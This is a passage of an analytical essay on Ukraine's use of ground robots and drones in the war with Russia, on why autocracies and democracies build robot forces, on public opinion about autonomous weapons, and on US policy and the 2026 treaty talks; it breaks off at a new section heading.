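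Ukraine's defence minister, Fedorov, says Kyiv aims to inflict at least 200 Russian losses per square kilometre (Mazurenko, 2026). He put the figure at 67 in October 2025, 165 in January, 244 in February, 254 in March and 179 in April. He attributed the rise partly to Ukraine's growing ability to strike well behind the front. Another cause was that Russian units could no longer use Starlink, the American satellite internet service, from February.

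The number of Russian casualties per square kilometre taken depends as much on how far Russia advances as on how many soldiers it loses. Fedorov counted 35,351 Russian casualties in March and 35,203 in April, but the ratio fell by 30% because Russia took about 197 square kilometres in April, compared with 139 in March. If Russia took no land, the ratio would be infinite, however few soldiers it lost. Russian soldiers who die defending against Ukrainian attacks also raise the ratio, although their deaths have nothing to do with a Russian advance.

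By October 2026 Russian casualties had passed the supposedly impossible level. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Defence Forces of Ukraine inflict record russian casualties in October* (2026) gives 54,400 casualties, the highest monthly total of the war, and implies that Russia captured about 86 square kilometres. Ukrinform's *Україна останні два місяці звільняє більше територій, ніж захоплює Росія* (2026) reports a lower figure from Khmara of more than 41,000 casualties, which covers only visually confirmed losses, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Україна останні два місяці звільняє більше територій, ніж захоплює РФ*. The Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American research group, put Russia's gains higher, at about 140 square kilometres, in an analysis summarised by ForUA's *Окупанти другий місяць поспіль втрачають позиції на ключових напрямках* (2026).

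| Russian casualties, October 2026 | Land Russia took | Casualties per square kilometre |
|---|---|---|
| 54,400 | 86 km² | about 630 |
| 54,400 | 140 km² | about 390 |
| 41,000 | 86 km² | about 480 |
| 41,000 | 140 km² | about 290 |

Every combination gives a figure well above 200. Russia was still taking land, but for the second month running it lost more land than it took, so Fedorov was right that advances with losses this high were barely worthwhile. Whether Ukraine met its monthly target of 50,000 depends on how losses are counted. It fell short by Fedorov's measure, which was losses confirmed on video.

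Ukraine does not publish its own casualty figures, citing operational secrecy, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine aims to inflict 200 Russian casualties per square kilometer of advance* (2026). Its citizens therefore hear a precise monthly figure for Russia's losses but none for Ukraine's, which limits how far they can hold their government to account for Ukrainian casualties.

### How a thin line stops an assault

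Livingstone lists what Ukraine uses in place of infantry: drones, ground robots, sensor networks, minefields, and artillery that fires at targets found by uncrewed machines. Attacking troops encounter them roughly in this order.

1. Drones and ground sensors look for the attackers, often with thermal cameras that pick out a warm body at night. Crews enter what they see in DELTA, Ukraine's battlefield software, so that other units nearby can see it too.
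2. Longer-range drones and missiles strike vehicles and supplies well behind the front, so that many attackers have to start walking early and with less equipment.
3. Mines slow the attackers down and push them onto a few usable paths, which drone crews can watch more easily.
4. Artillery fires at groups and at the places where they shelter. It can fire in weather that keeps small drones on the ground.
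5. Small attack drones hunt the remaining soldiers one or two at a time, including those who hide in cellars and tree lines.
6. Ground robots with machine guns or explosives block a path or attack a dugout that the Russians have reached. Other robots keep the defenders supplied with ammunition and batteries.
7. The few infantry soldiers in the line deal with whoever is left, and their presence keeps the position in Ukrainian hands.

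The layers' effects multiply. As an invented example, suppose 100 soldiers set out, and mines stop 10% of those who reach them, artillery 15%, drones 60% and armed robots 30%. About 21 get through. If fog grounds most of the drones and they stop only 10%, about 48 get through, too many for a dozen defenders to handle. A thinly held line therefore depends heavily on its strongest layer.

Weapons in different layers also help each other directly. Reuters journalists visited NC13, a robot unit of Ukraine's Third Army Corps, for *Behind the killer robots of Ukraine's new warfare 'revolution'*, published in The Jerusalem Post. The unit's deputy commander described an assault in which a robot's machine gun pinned the attackers down while explosive drones hit them from above. The corps commander, Andrii Biletskyi, said infantry now performs only 10% of the tasks it did before drones became widespread.

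Russian infiltrators get through the gaps in a line like this. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, October 26, 2025* (2025) describes the two sides' positions near one contested town as so intermingled that nobody could draw an exact front line. Machines can kill many infiltrators, but soldiers still have to search the cellars and retake the ground.

The lack of infantry also makes it hard for Ukraine to attack. A deputy commander near Pokrovsk told the Associated Press that his battalion had barely enough people and equipment to hold its sector, and that "to move forward would inevitably mean greater losses". Drones can weaken the Russians in front of him, but he has no spare soldiers to send forward.

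### What the robots do

Most Ukrainian robots carry supplies. As Bidochko describes the system, large trucks take supplies to distribution points in the rear, smaller vehicles take them closer, and soldiers used to carry them the rest of the way. Drones have made that last stretch much longer, and some soldiers have had to walk as far as 25 kilometres to reach or leave their positions. Robots now carry supplies to the front from the last point that ordinary vehicles can reach at tolerable risk. Heavy aerial drones also carry supplies, and deliver nearly all the food, water and ammunition at some of the most forward positions.

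Crews record completed robot missions in DELTA. The following figures come from the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Robots at work* (2026), Farrell's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026) and UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Robotic Army Is Growing Fast* (2026). *Ukraine's Robotic Army Is Growing Fast* gives a total of 203,019 missions for January to November, and subtracting the other months leaves about 28,500 for September.

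| Month in 2026 | Supply and evacuation missions | Change from the month before |
|---|---|---|
| January | 7,511 | – |
| February | 7,960 | +6% |
| March | 9,072 | +14% |
| April | 11,028 | +22% |
| May | 14,059 | +27% |
| June | 16,664 | +19% |
| July | 19,940 | +20% |
| August | 25,143 | +26% |
| September | about 28,500 | +13% |
| October | 31,398 | +10% |
| November | 31,769 | +1% |

The November total amounts to more than 1,000 missions a day. Growth has slowed sharply since August.

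Almost all of the growth in robot missions early in the year came from more units using robots. The number of such units rose from 117 at the start of the year to 230 by early June, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Robot Army Has Already Completed 50,000 Battlefield Missions This Year* (2026). Missions rose by about the same proportion between January and May, so the average unit was not using robots more often.

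Units also have a reason to record every trip, because each mission earns them points they can exchange for drones, robots and jamming equipment in an online shop. Specialists from Brave1, the government's defence technology agency, verify the results, according to UNITED24 Media. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 9,000 frontline missions in March* (2026) says that DELTA had recently expanded its reporting of robot missions, so some of the increase may reflect better records. Because crews log successful missions, the totals don't show how many robots failed to arrive.

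Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade moved 30 tonnes by robot in January 2025 and 300 tonnes a year later. A robot typically carries 200 to 300 kilograms, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Machines instead of people* (2026), so delivering 300 tonnes takes 1,000 to 1,500 robot trips. A soldier carrying 30 kilograms at a time would need 10,000 trips. The brigade also reports that robots now carry out all of its battlefield evacuations of wounded and dead soldiers.

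In the same brigade, about 95% of robot tasks are supply or evacuation, and only 2% are combat. If that share held for the whole army, Ukrainian robots would have fought about 670 times in November. The true number is probably lower, because this brigade has a specialised robot battalion and most others do not. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month* reported only "dozens" of robot assaults by September.

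Supply and evacuation robots still need people to support them. A soldier interviewed by Small Wars Journal (2025) said evacuations also require diversions, artillery and covering drones. Another unit had lost only two robots in its previous 60 missions, one through operator error. Crews often drive the robots at night, when they are harder to spot, according to the Lowy Institute. Euromaidan Press' *As UGV adoption soars, Ukraine must write the playbook* reports that many robots arrive without thermal cameras or the Starlink terminals that operators need. Crews may have to add this equipment themselves.

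### Plans to replace a third of the infantry

Zelensky ordered Ukrainian industry to supply at least 50,000 ground robots in 2026. By the middle of the year, the government had contracted for about 25,000, twice as many as in all of 2025, according to ForUA's *Україна хоче замінити третину піхоти роботами* (2026), which summarises a Forbes report. The defence ministry gave a slightly lower number, over 22,000. These figures count contracts, not deliveries, but an official at Brave1 said deliveries could exceed the president's target.

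The same article suggests that robots could eventually take over up to a third of infantry functions at the front. The Third Army Corps is more ambitious and aims to replace about a third of its frontline troops by the end of 2026. *Ukraine's ground robots are becoming a manpower strategy* (Meanwhile in Ukraine, 2026) cautions that this is one corps' ambition and that the armed forces as a whole have no such target.

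Robots that performed a third of the infantry's functions would free fewer than a third of its soldiers. Suppose three soldiers hold a post and each spends a third of their time fetching supplies. A robot that brings everything to them saves one soldier's worth of work, but the post may still need three people to keep watch around the clock. Robots can more easily replace whole soldiers behind the post, where some do nothing but carry supplies or the wounded.

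In Ukraine's largest recent success, the Third Army Corps retook more than 176 square kilometres near the town of Lyman in September and October 2026, in an operation called Vivaldi. NC13's commander, Mykola Zinkevych, said robots did up to 80% of the supply work and 90% of the evacuations there, and replaced about 6,000 infantry soldiers. Channel 24's *Первый в истории штурм с использованием исключительно роботов* (2026) repeats the 6,000 figure without explaining how he reached it, and the figure reflects well on the unit he leads. It probably refers to soldiers who would have carried supplies and the wounded, since Ukrainian infantry still had to take and hold the land.

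### Four operations

In December 2024 the Khartiia brigade of Ukraine's National Guard attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, with dozens of uncrewed machines and no infantry. Some ground robots carried machine guns, others laid or cleared mines, and aerial drones scouted and dropped bombs. Bidochko calls it Ukraine's first fully robotised operation using ground robots. Khartiia later used ground robots and small attack drones in a similar attack on a Russian strongpoint near Kupiansk. The brigade still considers supply its robots' most important job.

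In the next operation, Ukrainian soldiers used robots to rescue a comrade who, by November 2025, had spent 33 days trapped near Russian positions. They sent six robots, one after another, and the Russians or the terrain destroyed them all. The seventh travelled 64 kilometres in total and brought him back alive.

Bidochko thinks it was reasonable to lose seven robots rescuing one man, when the alternative was sending rescue teams repeatedly over the same ground. A commander who had only people to send might well have stopped after one or two attempts, or never tried. In that case the robots prevented one death, the trapped soldier's, by making possible a rescue that would otherwise have been too dangerous. Such trips can be slow. Near Pokrovsk in March 2026, a robot needed 12 hours to travel about 12 kilometres each way and collect a casualty. A drone hit it and the operators briefly lost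 contact, but the wounded soldier survived.

In July 2026 an uncrewed Ukrainian boat landed a ground robot on the Kinburn Spit, a strip of Russian-held land on the Black Sea. The robot, which had a remotely operated machine gun with AI-assisted targeting, drove inland and opened fire. The soldiers of the 123rd Brigade who carried out the mission believe it was the first of its kind. Ukrainian commandos had raided the spit in August 2024, when they fought, destroyed equipment and withdrew.

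Withdrawing is often the most dangerous part of a raid, and a robot does not have to come back. But it cannot do some things commandos can, such as search a building or take documents. The landing is good evidence that the method works, but there is little evidence that it achieved much, because the account comes from the brigade itself and does not give Russian losses.

The largest robot assault so far failed. In early November 2026 Russian Telegram channels reported that the Third Army Corps had sent 28 armed ground robots against Russian positions near Lyman. Defense Express' *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman* gives their breakdown of the force:

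- 18 robots with two AT4 anti-tank launchers each
- 2 robots with Mk 19 automatic grenade launchers
- 8 robots packed with explosives, to detonate at the Russian positions

Each AT4 fires only once, so the 18 launcher robots had 36 shots between them and were useless after that. The grenade launchers were presumably meant to suppress the Russians from a distance while the other robots closed in. According to Channel 24, the target was a unit of Russia's 144th Motor Rifle Division near the Chornyi Zherebets river. Russian forces stopped the robots with attack drones and with bombs dropped from other drones.

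No Ukrainian soldiers died in the assault because none took part. Channel 24 called it the first assault to use only robots, but Khartiia had carried out one nearly two years earlier. Video of the fighting exists, but almost everything else known about the battle comes from Ukraine, which won it.

Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, expects that the defeat will not matter much, because Ukraine is building robots by the tens of thousands and the next 28 might get through. This is the reasoning behind human waves, in which the attacker sends more troops than the defenders can stop in time. For example, if robots have to cross 10 kilometres at 15 kilometres per hour, the crossing takes 40 minutes, and defenders who destroy seven robots every ten minutes will stop all 28. If Ukraine sends 60 robots against the same defence, 32 will arrive. But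 the defenders can also add more drones, which are usually much cheaper than the robots they destroy, so sending more robots does not guarantee success.

Any robots that did get through would still struggle to hold the ground. ISW's experts think ground robots cannot clear or hold territory on their own, according to ForUA's summary of the Forbes report. Reuters reported that they cannot clear a trench or building as an infantry team can. Some Russian soldiers have surrendered to robots, but a soldier who refuses can stay in his cellar. The Lowy Institute considers the surrender of three Russians near Lyman in January 2026 probably the first to a remotely piloted ground vehicle.

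### Almost all of it is remote control

Remote operators steered and fired nearly all of these machines. When Reuters visited NC13, the operators sat at screens with handheld controllers, talked over Discord, and fired a robot's machine gun at a tree line. Starlink is the army's standard link for driving robots over long distances. The head of Ark Robotics estimates that at most 1% of combat systems are truly autonomous, which fits these descriptions, although it is one manufacturer's guess.

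AI mostly helps the operator detect targets. The Ukrainian company DevDroid has added software that uses several cameras, including thermal ones, to detect and identify people and movement at longer range. The machine gun on the Kinburn robot had similar assistance. Detecting a target is a separate step from deciding to fire, and the makers or users describe both weapons as remotely operated, so neither robot is an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition.

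Press descriptions of the robots' autonomy can be misleading. Channel 24 writes that the Third Army Corps can drop robots from heavy drones more than 10 kilometres behind Russian lines, and that the robots then move "autonomously" towards their targets. If that is accurate, the robots probably follow a route without being steered. The same article describes the 28-robot assault as remote-controlled, and says that hills and vegetation make it harder to keep contact with a robot on the ground than with a drone in the air. It proposes fibre-optic cables and more AI as remedies.

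Ukraine's robots also depend on a private American company for Starlink. Russia's units suffered when they lost the service in February, and losing it would hurt Ukraine far more because its supply system relies on Starlink. Developers are building mesh networks, in which robots, relay drones and base stations pass signals to one another, partly so that jamming one link does not strand a robot.

### Scarcity or fear of casualties

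Ukrainian officials nearly always say that robots save lives. The defence ministry says its main objective is to reduce the risk to soldiers, and the 7th Rapid Response Air Assault Corps (2025) says it invests in robots because preserving its soldiers' lives is a top priority. These statements are plausible but prove little about motives, because any army would make them and a government worried only about troop numbers would also want its soldiers to survive.

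The rescue of the trapped soldier is better evidence of concern for lives. After 33 days under fire, he was unlikely to return to the front soon, so his value as a replacement cannot explain the loss of six robots. But soldiers fight better if they believe someone will come for them, so even a commander concerned only with military results has a reason to attempt a rescue.

The leading users of ground robots are some of Ukraine's strongest units, rather than those with the fewest soldiers. The 3rd Assault Brigade earned the most points for robot missions in March, and its parent formation, the Third Army Corps, is among Ukraine's best. Good units find it easier to attract engineers, train operators and experiment. A lack of soldiers may still be part of the explanation, but the comparison shows that an army needs skilled people before it can replace others with machines.

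Timing is also a problem for both explanations. Ukraine has been short of soldiers and anxious about casualties since 2022, yet it ran few robot missions until late 2025. The kill zone changed in that time. Farrell attributes the investment in robots to Russian drones, which had effectively stopped ordinary vehicles from bringing in supplies, relieving troops and evacuating the wounded. Even an army with plenty of soldiers and no concern for their lives would have to get ammunition to the front, and soldiers on foot carry very little.

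Russia's behaviour supports this. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*, reports a Ukrainian claim that robot losses are forcing Russia to use soldiers and armoured vehicles for supply runs. The figure of 4,000 is doubtful, because the General Staff's own count since 2022 was only 3,213. Even so, Russia evidently sends many robots across the kill zone, although it readily accepts heavy infantry losses.

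A shortage of soldiers still explains why Ukraine wants robots to do more than carry supplies and to take over a third of the infantry's work. Its 12 soldiers on 10 kilometres of front cannot do more, and no replacements are coming. A robot with a machine gun cannot clear a trench, so an army with full units would have less reason to build one.

But the shortage of infantry is partly political, because Ukraine does not mobilise men under 25 and has not found a way to make 2 million others serve. Stricter measures would be unpopular, and many men avoid the army because they fear being killed. Aversion to casualties therefore affects the government mainly through the draft. Voters have had no chance to punish Zelensky at an election for the number of dead, but men who refuse to join the army leave him short of infantry every month.

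## Why autocracies also want robot forces, and what restrains democracies

Autocrats have some reasons to build robot forces that mostly don't apply to elected leaders. In *Who'll want artificially intelligent weapons?* (2016), an essay promoted by the Washington think tank CNAS, Michael Horowitz warned that a discussion limited to wealthy democracies "may miss important underlying trends". Ten years later China and Russia both have large programmes, although we would expect autocracies to lag behind democracies if fear of casualties were the main reason to build robot forces.

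### Six national programmes

American officials have cited casualties as one reason among several for building robot forces. In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy defence secretary, announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. She wanted them mainly to offset China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and people, and added that they would put fewer Americans in the line of fire. According to press reports, the armed forces had received only hundreds by the end of that period. In his July 2025 memorandum on "drone dominance", Hegseth stressed that America's adversaries were making millions of cheap drones a year. He wanted every army squad to have small attack drones by the end of September 2026, and later set a goal of buying hundreds of thousands by 2027. Most such drones are remote-controlled.

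China's Communist Party has a similar aim. Its recommendations for the 2026–2030 five-year plan, which the Central Committee adopted in October 2025, call for faster development of uncrewed and "intelligent" combat forces and of defences against them. China does not publish the size of these forces. A parade in Beijing in September 2025 included ground robots, large underwater drones and uncrewed combat aircraft, but a parade cannot show how many the military has or how well they work.

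Russia announced in November 2025 that it had formed a separate branch of its armed forces for uncrewed systems, more than a year after Ukraine did the same. The delay fits the popular argument, but Putin said that his forces had received more than 1.5 million drones in 2024, and Russia has also fielded the V2U, which can reportedly pick its own targets.

Taiwan's defence ministry announced in July 2025 that it planned to buy 48,750 drones over the next two years, about 3% of the number Putin gave for 2024 alone. That November the government proposed a special budget to pay for about 200,000 drones and more than 1,000 uncrewed boats by 2033. Taiwan has a military reason to want machines, because China has more than ten times as many troops. But opposition parties controlled the legislature, and they delayed the purchase by refusing for months to consider the budget.

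South Korea, which is running short of young men, said in September 2025 that it would train 500,000 "drone warriors", in effect its whole army. The plan gives soldiers drones to use but does not by itself replace any soldiers.

Israel comes closest to fitting the popular argument. It fights with conscripts and reservists, whose families vote. In Gaza it has sent remote-controlled bulldozers, and old armoured personnel carriers packed with explosives, into streets where fighters might have ambushed its soldiers. But the army has also said it is short of about 12,000 soldiers, which may partly explain its use of these machines.

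Democracies do not clearly lead in this group. All six governments also believe they face a dangerous military rival, so comparing them cannot separate the effect of that threat from the effect of elections.

In *Who's Prone to Drone?*, Horowitz, Joshua Schwartz and Matthew Fuhrmann tracked which countries acquired armed drones between 1994 and 2019. After China entered the export market around 2011, autocracies became more likely than democracies to acquire them. Before then, many autocracies may have wanted armed drones but been unable to buy them, because the United States refused to sell them to most countries. Early counts of owners, such as Sauer and Schörnig's list for 2011, partly reflect who could find a seller.

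### Machines that do not refuse orders

A ruler who orders troops to fire on a crowd cannot be sure that they will obey. In August 1991 Soviet special forces balked at storming the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed. In May 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing. The army court-martialled him and sent the soldiers in under other commanders, so a refusal does not always prevent a massacre. Armed men can also turn on the ruler himself. The mercenaries of the Wagner Group marched towards Moscow in June 2023.

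Heather Roff, an American researcher who studies the ethics of autonomous weapons, discussed this problem in a 2016 essay for Duck of Minerva, a blog about international relations. She drew on selectorate theory, which holds that leaders stay in power by rewarding the supporters they depend on. A ruler who governs by force has to keep the people who use that force content. If autonomous weapons replaced them, he would not have to pay them, promote them or worry that they might change their minds. Linked to systems that recognise people's faces and track their movements and online activity, the weapons could find opponents as well as attack them. The ruler might then be able to keep even his inner circle loyal through fear instead of rewards.

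Roff expected such weapons to spread as drones had, through open sales or a black market, so a country would not have to invent them to use them this way. She thought authoritarian governments would have strong reasons to buy them for use at home.

Roff accepted the objection that no ruler can govern with weapons alone, because the people who run the ministries want something in return. But she argued that every tyranny so far has relied on human beings to terrorise the population, so history is a poor guide to one that does not. Another objection is that people might eventually rise up against constant surveillance and terror. Roff replied that they might not, especially if the ruler had foreign aid or other easy income, and that even a few successful tyrants would attract imitators.

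The essay is a thought experiment. Ten years later, there is no good public evidence that any government polices its citizens with weapons that choose their own targets. But a reader's comment below it described a version that needs much less advanced technology, in which people remotely operate riot-control robots. There could be fewer operators than the police they replaced, and digital records would make them easier to supervise. They could also work unarmed in a few buildings, where a small number of armed loyalists could watch them.

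Suppose a ruler replaces 50,000 riot police with robots that need 5,000 operators and 500 armed guards. He has to keep 5,500 people loyal, about a ninth as many as before. But each operator controls as much force as ten police officers did, so if 100 operators refuse an order, the ruler loses 2% of his force, compared with 0.2% if 100 police officers had refused. The robots help him only if he can choose and watch the operators much more carefully than he could the police.

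According to the same comment, robots could make repression less conspicuous. A policeman who fears for his life may shoot, and a dead protester can become a symbol that brings more people onto the streets. A robot's operator is in no danger, so he can use tear gas and wait.

Democracies have used machines in this way too. In July 2016 police in Dallas killed a gunman with an explosive carried by a remote-controlled bomb-disposal robot. In 2022 the Israeli army installed remote-controlled guns in the occupied West Bank, including at a refugee camp. The guns could fire tear gas, stun grenades and sponge-tipped bullets. The Palestinians who live there cannot vote in Israeli elections. An elected government can therefore have the same reason as an autocrat to automate control over people who have no say in choosing it.

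### Money without skilled soldiers

Jason Matheny, who became president of the American research organisation RAND in 2022, has pointed out that rich states with too few skilled people are also likely buyers of cheap autonomous weapons. Such states can already buy advanced tanks and aircraft, but often struggle to use and maintain them. Weapons that needed little skill would remove much of that handicap.

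The United Arab Emirates shows why a rich autocracy might want robot forces. Only about a million of its roughly 10 million residents are citizens. In September 2015 a single missile killed at least 45 of its soldiers in Yemen, and within a few months the Emirates had sent hundreds of Colombian mercenaries there. It has also bought armed drones from China. Its rulers cannot be voted out, but with so few citizens, they have still tried to limit how many die.

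Caitlin Talmadge's *The Dictator's Army* (2015) explains that autocrats who fear a coup tend to promote officers for loyalty, restrict training and keep units from working together. These measures protect the ruler but make the army worse at fighting other states. Autonomous weapons might let him have an effective force while keeping his officers weak.

China's army lacks experience because it has not fought a major war since 1979. For years its own newspapers have criticised officers who cannot judge a situation, make a decision or deal with the unexpected. Software that helped with those tasks would appeal to the party leadership even if the leadership expected no casualties.

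Matheny's point applies to weapons that are autonomous and simple to use, and few such weapons exist. Ukraine's ground robots still need skilled operators and mechanics. A state with weak human capital would have to hire foreigners to run machines like these, as it may already do for its aircraft.

### New people to depend on

A ruler who replaces soldiers with robots, which cannot mutiny, comes to depend on the engineers who maintain them, the companies that supply parts and software, and the officers who hold the access codes. Whoever sends the robots orders can use them in a mutiny. A general who plans a coup today has to persuade or deceive thousands of soldiers, but with a largely autonomous force he might need only a handful of technicians.

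The ruler could divide control by requiring two rival officials to approve every order. This makes a coup harder, but it slows the force down and lets either official block an order in an emergency. The comment on Roff's essay raised the same problem for democracies, which will have to decide who may command automated police and soldiers and how to check the programmers' work. It suggested cryptography as part of the answer. Elected leaders could also misuse such a force, since they would no longer need thousands of soldiers willing to carry out an unlawful order.

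Rulers have had trouble trusting the people who buy their weapons. In 2023 Xi Jinping removed his defence minister, Li Shangfu, who had previously run the department that bought the army's equipment. The party later expelled Li for corruption. If corruption can reach an arms-buying programme as closely watched as China's, a less capable state is unlikely to be able to inspect every line of its robots' code.

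Most autocracies could not build a robot force themselves and would have to buy one from China, Turkey or another exporter. The seller could stop sending parts and updates, or might secretly keep the ability to switch the machines off. Russian units suffered from this kind of dependence when they lost Starlink. Hackers could also attack the robots, and the groups that broke into Russia's statistics agency would presumably consider its police robots a more valuable target.

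Roff's argument is therefore strongest for a country like China, which has the industry to build its own machines and a party organisation that can supervise the builders. In other countries, robot forces would make a ruler less dependent on his own soldiers but more dependent on foreign suppliers.

### How firm public unease is

Most people oppose weapons that decide by themselves whom to kill. The political scientist Charli Carpenter found that about 55% of American adults opposed them. *Algorithmic Aversion?*, a paper that reviews earlier surveys, reports about 61% opposition in polls that Ipsos conducted in many countries for Human Rights Watch. Campaigners for a ban use such figures as a legal argument as well as a political one, because the Martens Clause in a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions prohibits means of warfare that conflict with the "dictates of public conscience".

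These polls mostly asked about the weapons without saying when or why anyone would use them. Horowitz gave Americans more context and found that their opposition weakened when autonomous weapons were more useful than the alternatives. Duck of Minerva's *How not to measure the public conscience* (2016) objects that he primed people to think about usefulness and left out side effects and moral concerns. On this view, he measured when people will set their moral beliefs aside rather than what those beliefs are.

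In *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (Duck of Minerva, 2016), Horowitz explains that he was testing how deep public opposition went. If people had still objected to weapons that worked better or protected American troops, he would have taken that as strong evidence of deep opposition. His results do not show what people would think after hearing both sides. But a government that wants such weapons will tell voters that they save soldiers' lives, and his results suggest that this will persuade some of them. A democracy's concern for its soldiers can therefore weaken its reluctance to let machines kill without supervision.

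*Algorithmic Aversion?* looked more closely at what people object to. In the study, 999 Americans each read one of five versions of a story in which a commander on a UN-mandated mission has to attack insurgents. They then chose between a remote-controlled drone and an autonomous one for the attack. The versions differed in how likely each drone was to hit the wrong target and in whether the story named military leaders as responsible for any civilian deaths.

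People initially had a strong preference for the remote-controlled drone. When the autonomous drone was even slightly less likely to misidentify its target, opinion shifted rapidly towards it. Telling people that an officer would be accountable made no detectable difference, although 53% of opponents in a 2020 Ipsos poll had agreed that such weapons would be unaccountable. A follow-up survey found only limited evidence that concern for human dignity increased opposition. Most participants seem to have objected to autonomous weapons mainly because they expected them to make mistakes, which engineers may be able to reduce.

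That experiment covered only Americans, who may not think like people elsewhere. Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, in *Mind over Metal*, ran a similar one in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. They preregistered it, recording their plans before collecting the data so that they could not quietly change the question to suit the answers. They varied what they told participants about the risk of hitting the wrong target, and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. Earlier American experiments had often made terrorists the enemy, which might have made any weapon look more acceptable.

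According to *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, Peace Research Center Prague's summary of the study, information about risk affected people similarly in all four countries. The enemy's identity had no significant effect. Chinese participants supported autonomous weapons more than participants in the three democracies did.

A study with only one autocracy cannot show whether the higher Chinese support comes from authoritarian rule or from something else distinctive about China. Authoritarian rule could explain it, because China's government controls the news and faces no independent campaign against such weapons, and people there may also hesitate to criticise the army in a survey.

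*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports another survey, in which Ipsos questioned 1,000 people in each of nine countries in January 2026. Support for military uses of AI was higher in China than in the European countries, but it was also higher in Taiwan, which is a democracy. China and Taiwan might fight each other, so their security situation could explain the higher support just as well as autocracy could. A more favourable view of technology could also explain it equally well.

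Participants rated six uses of AI, from analysing satellite images to a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units with no human involved. The defence system had the least support in every country, but its average rating fell below the middle of the seven-point scale only in Britain, at 3.89. An offensive weapon would probably have had less support.

People who thought AI was good for society were much more likely to support its military use, and people with hawkish views were somewhat more likely to. Moral opposition to autonomous killing lowered support for the fully autonomous system but not for military AI in general. Differences between countries accounted for only about 5% of the variation in support, and the rest was among people in the same country. Jungherr and colleagues did not survey Russia, Israel, South Korea or Ukraine, where opinions may differ.

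Public unease is therefore a weak restraint. People object mainly to machines that kill without supervision, and their unease would probably shrink if those machines became more accurate. None of these studies shows that public opinion has stopped a government from building a weapon.

### Military policy and company refusals

The main American rule, Directive 3000.09, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack. Senior officials must review many such weapons before development and again before the armed forces use them, but the deputy defence secretary can waive the review for urgent military need. Because the directive is a policy, not a law, the Pentagon can rewrite it without asking Congress, for example after the review that the White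 House ordered.

Horowitz oversaw the office that last rewrote the directive. In the ChinaTalk interview *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, he says that about 40 militaries have used autonomous weapons since the 1980s. Many of these are defensive systems, such as guns that shoot down missiles approaching a ship. ChinaTalk summarises his view as being that the danger lies more in "generals over-trusting their dashboards" than in killer drones. If he is right, having a person approve every attack may offer little protection, because that person may accept whatever the software recommends.

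The interview followed a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models. In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow every lawful military use of its models. Anthropic refused to permit fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain. Within hours, Anthropic's competitor OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon.

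Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that current AI was not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, but he did not rule them out forever. His objection resembles the one that most influenced participants in *Algorithmic Aversion?*, and both would weaken as the technology improved.

Refusals like this usually change who does the work. In 2018, after thousands of employees protested, Google decided not to renew its contract for Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage. Other companies took over, and in February 2025 Google dropped its promise not to develop AI for weapons. A refusal can still delay the work, particularly if few other companies can do it equally well.

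Companies in autocracies have less freedom to refuse military work, though some have tried to avoid it. In 2022 the Chinese manufacturer Unitree joined Boston Dynamics and other robot makers in promising not to arm their general-purpose robots. Two years later the Chinese army displayed a robot dog with a rifle on its back, which observers identified as a Unitree model. Unitree said it did not sell to the military. A company that sells robots on the open market cannot easily control what its customers attach to them.

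### The treaty talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

Supporters of a new treaty had high hopes for the convention's review conference in Geneva in November 2026. In a June paper, the International Committee of the Red Cross asked states to use the conference to start negotiating binding rules, and it wanted the UN General Assembly to back the effort (ICRC, 2026). In August, its president and the UN secretary-general said in a joint statement that a race towards greater autonomy was "already well underway" (ABC News, *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*). 163 states then voted for a General Assembly resolution on the subject (Stop Killer Robots,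 *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*).

The conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), members instead gave a group of government experts 2027 and 2028 to draft an international instrument, and will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the meeting called this a significant step forward, while the Red Cross regretted the outcome.

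Support for binding rules did not follow regime type. The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, a Reuters report, says that about 100 countries wanted binding rules and that the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed. Seven democracies, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led the effort for a treaty. The United States preferred voluntary standards. Russia argued that the existing laws of war were sufficient and raised procedural objections.

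China has taken a more ambiguous position. It has said since 2018 that it favours a ban, but the ban described in its working papers would cover only weapons that are at once lethal, fully autonomous, indiscriminate, able to learn in unexpected ways and impossible to switch off. Hardly any army would want such a weapon, so a ban on those terms would restrict China very little.

The resolution had the support of 163 governments, but roughly 100 wanted binding rules, which suggests that many support regulation only when it doesn't bind them. Countries that build many weapons have the most to lose from a treaty, whether or not they are democracies.

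Even a strong treaty would not restrict most of today's military robots, because the negotiations concern only autonomous weapons. A government could replace much of its infantry with armed, remote-controlled machines and still comply. The treaty would constrain that government only if it later wanted the machines to fire by themselves.

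## How robot forces change the balance of military strength

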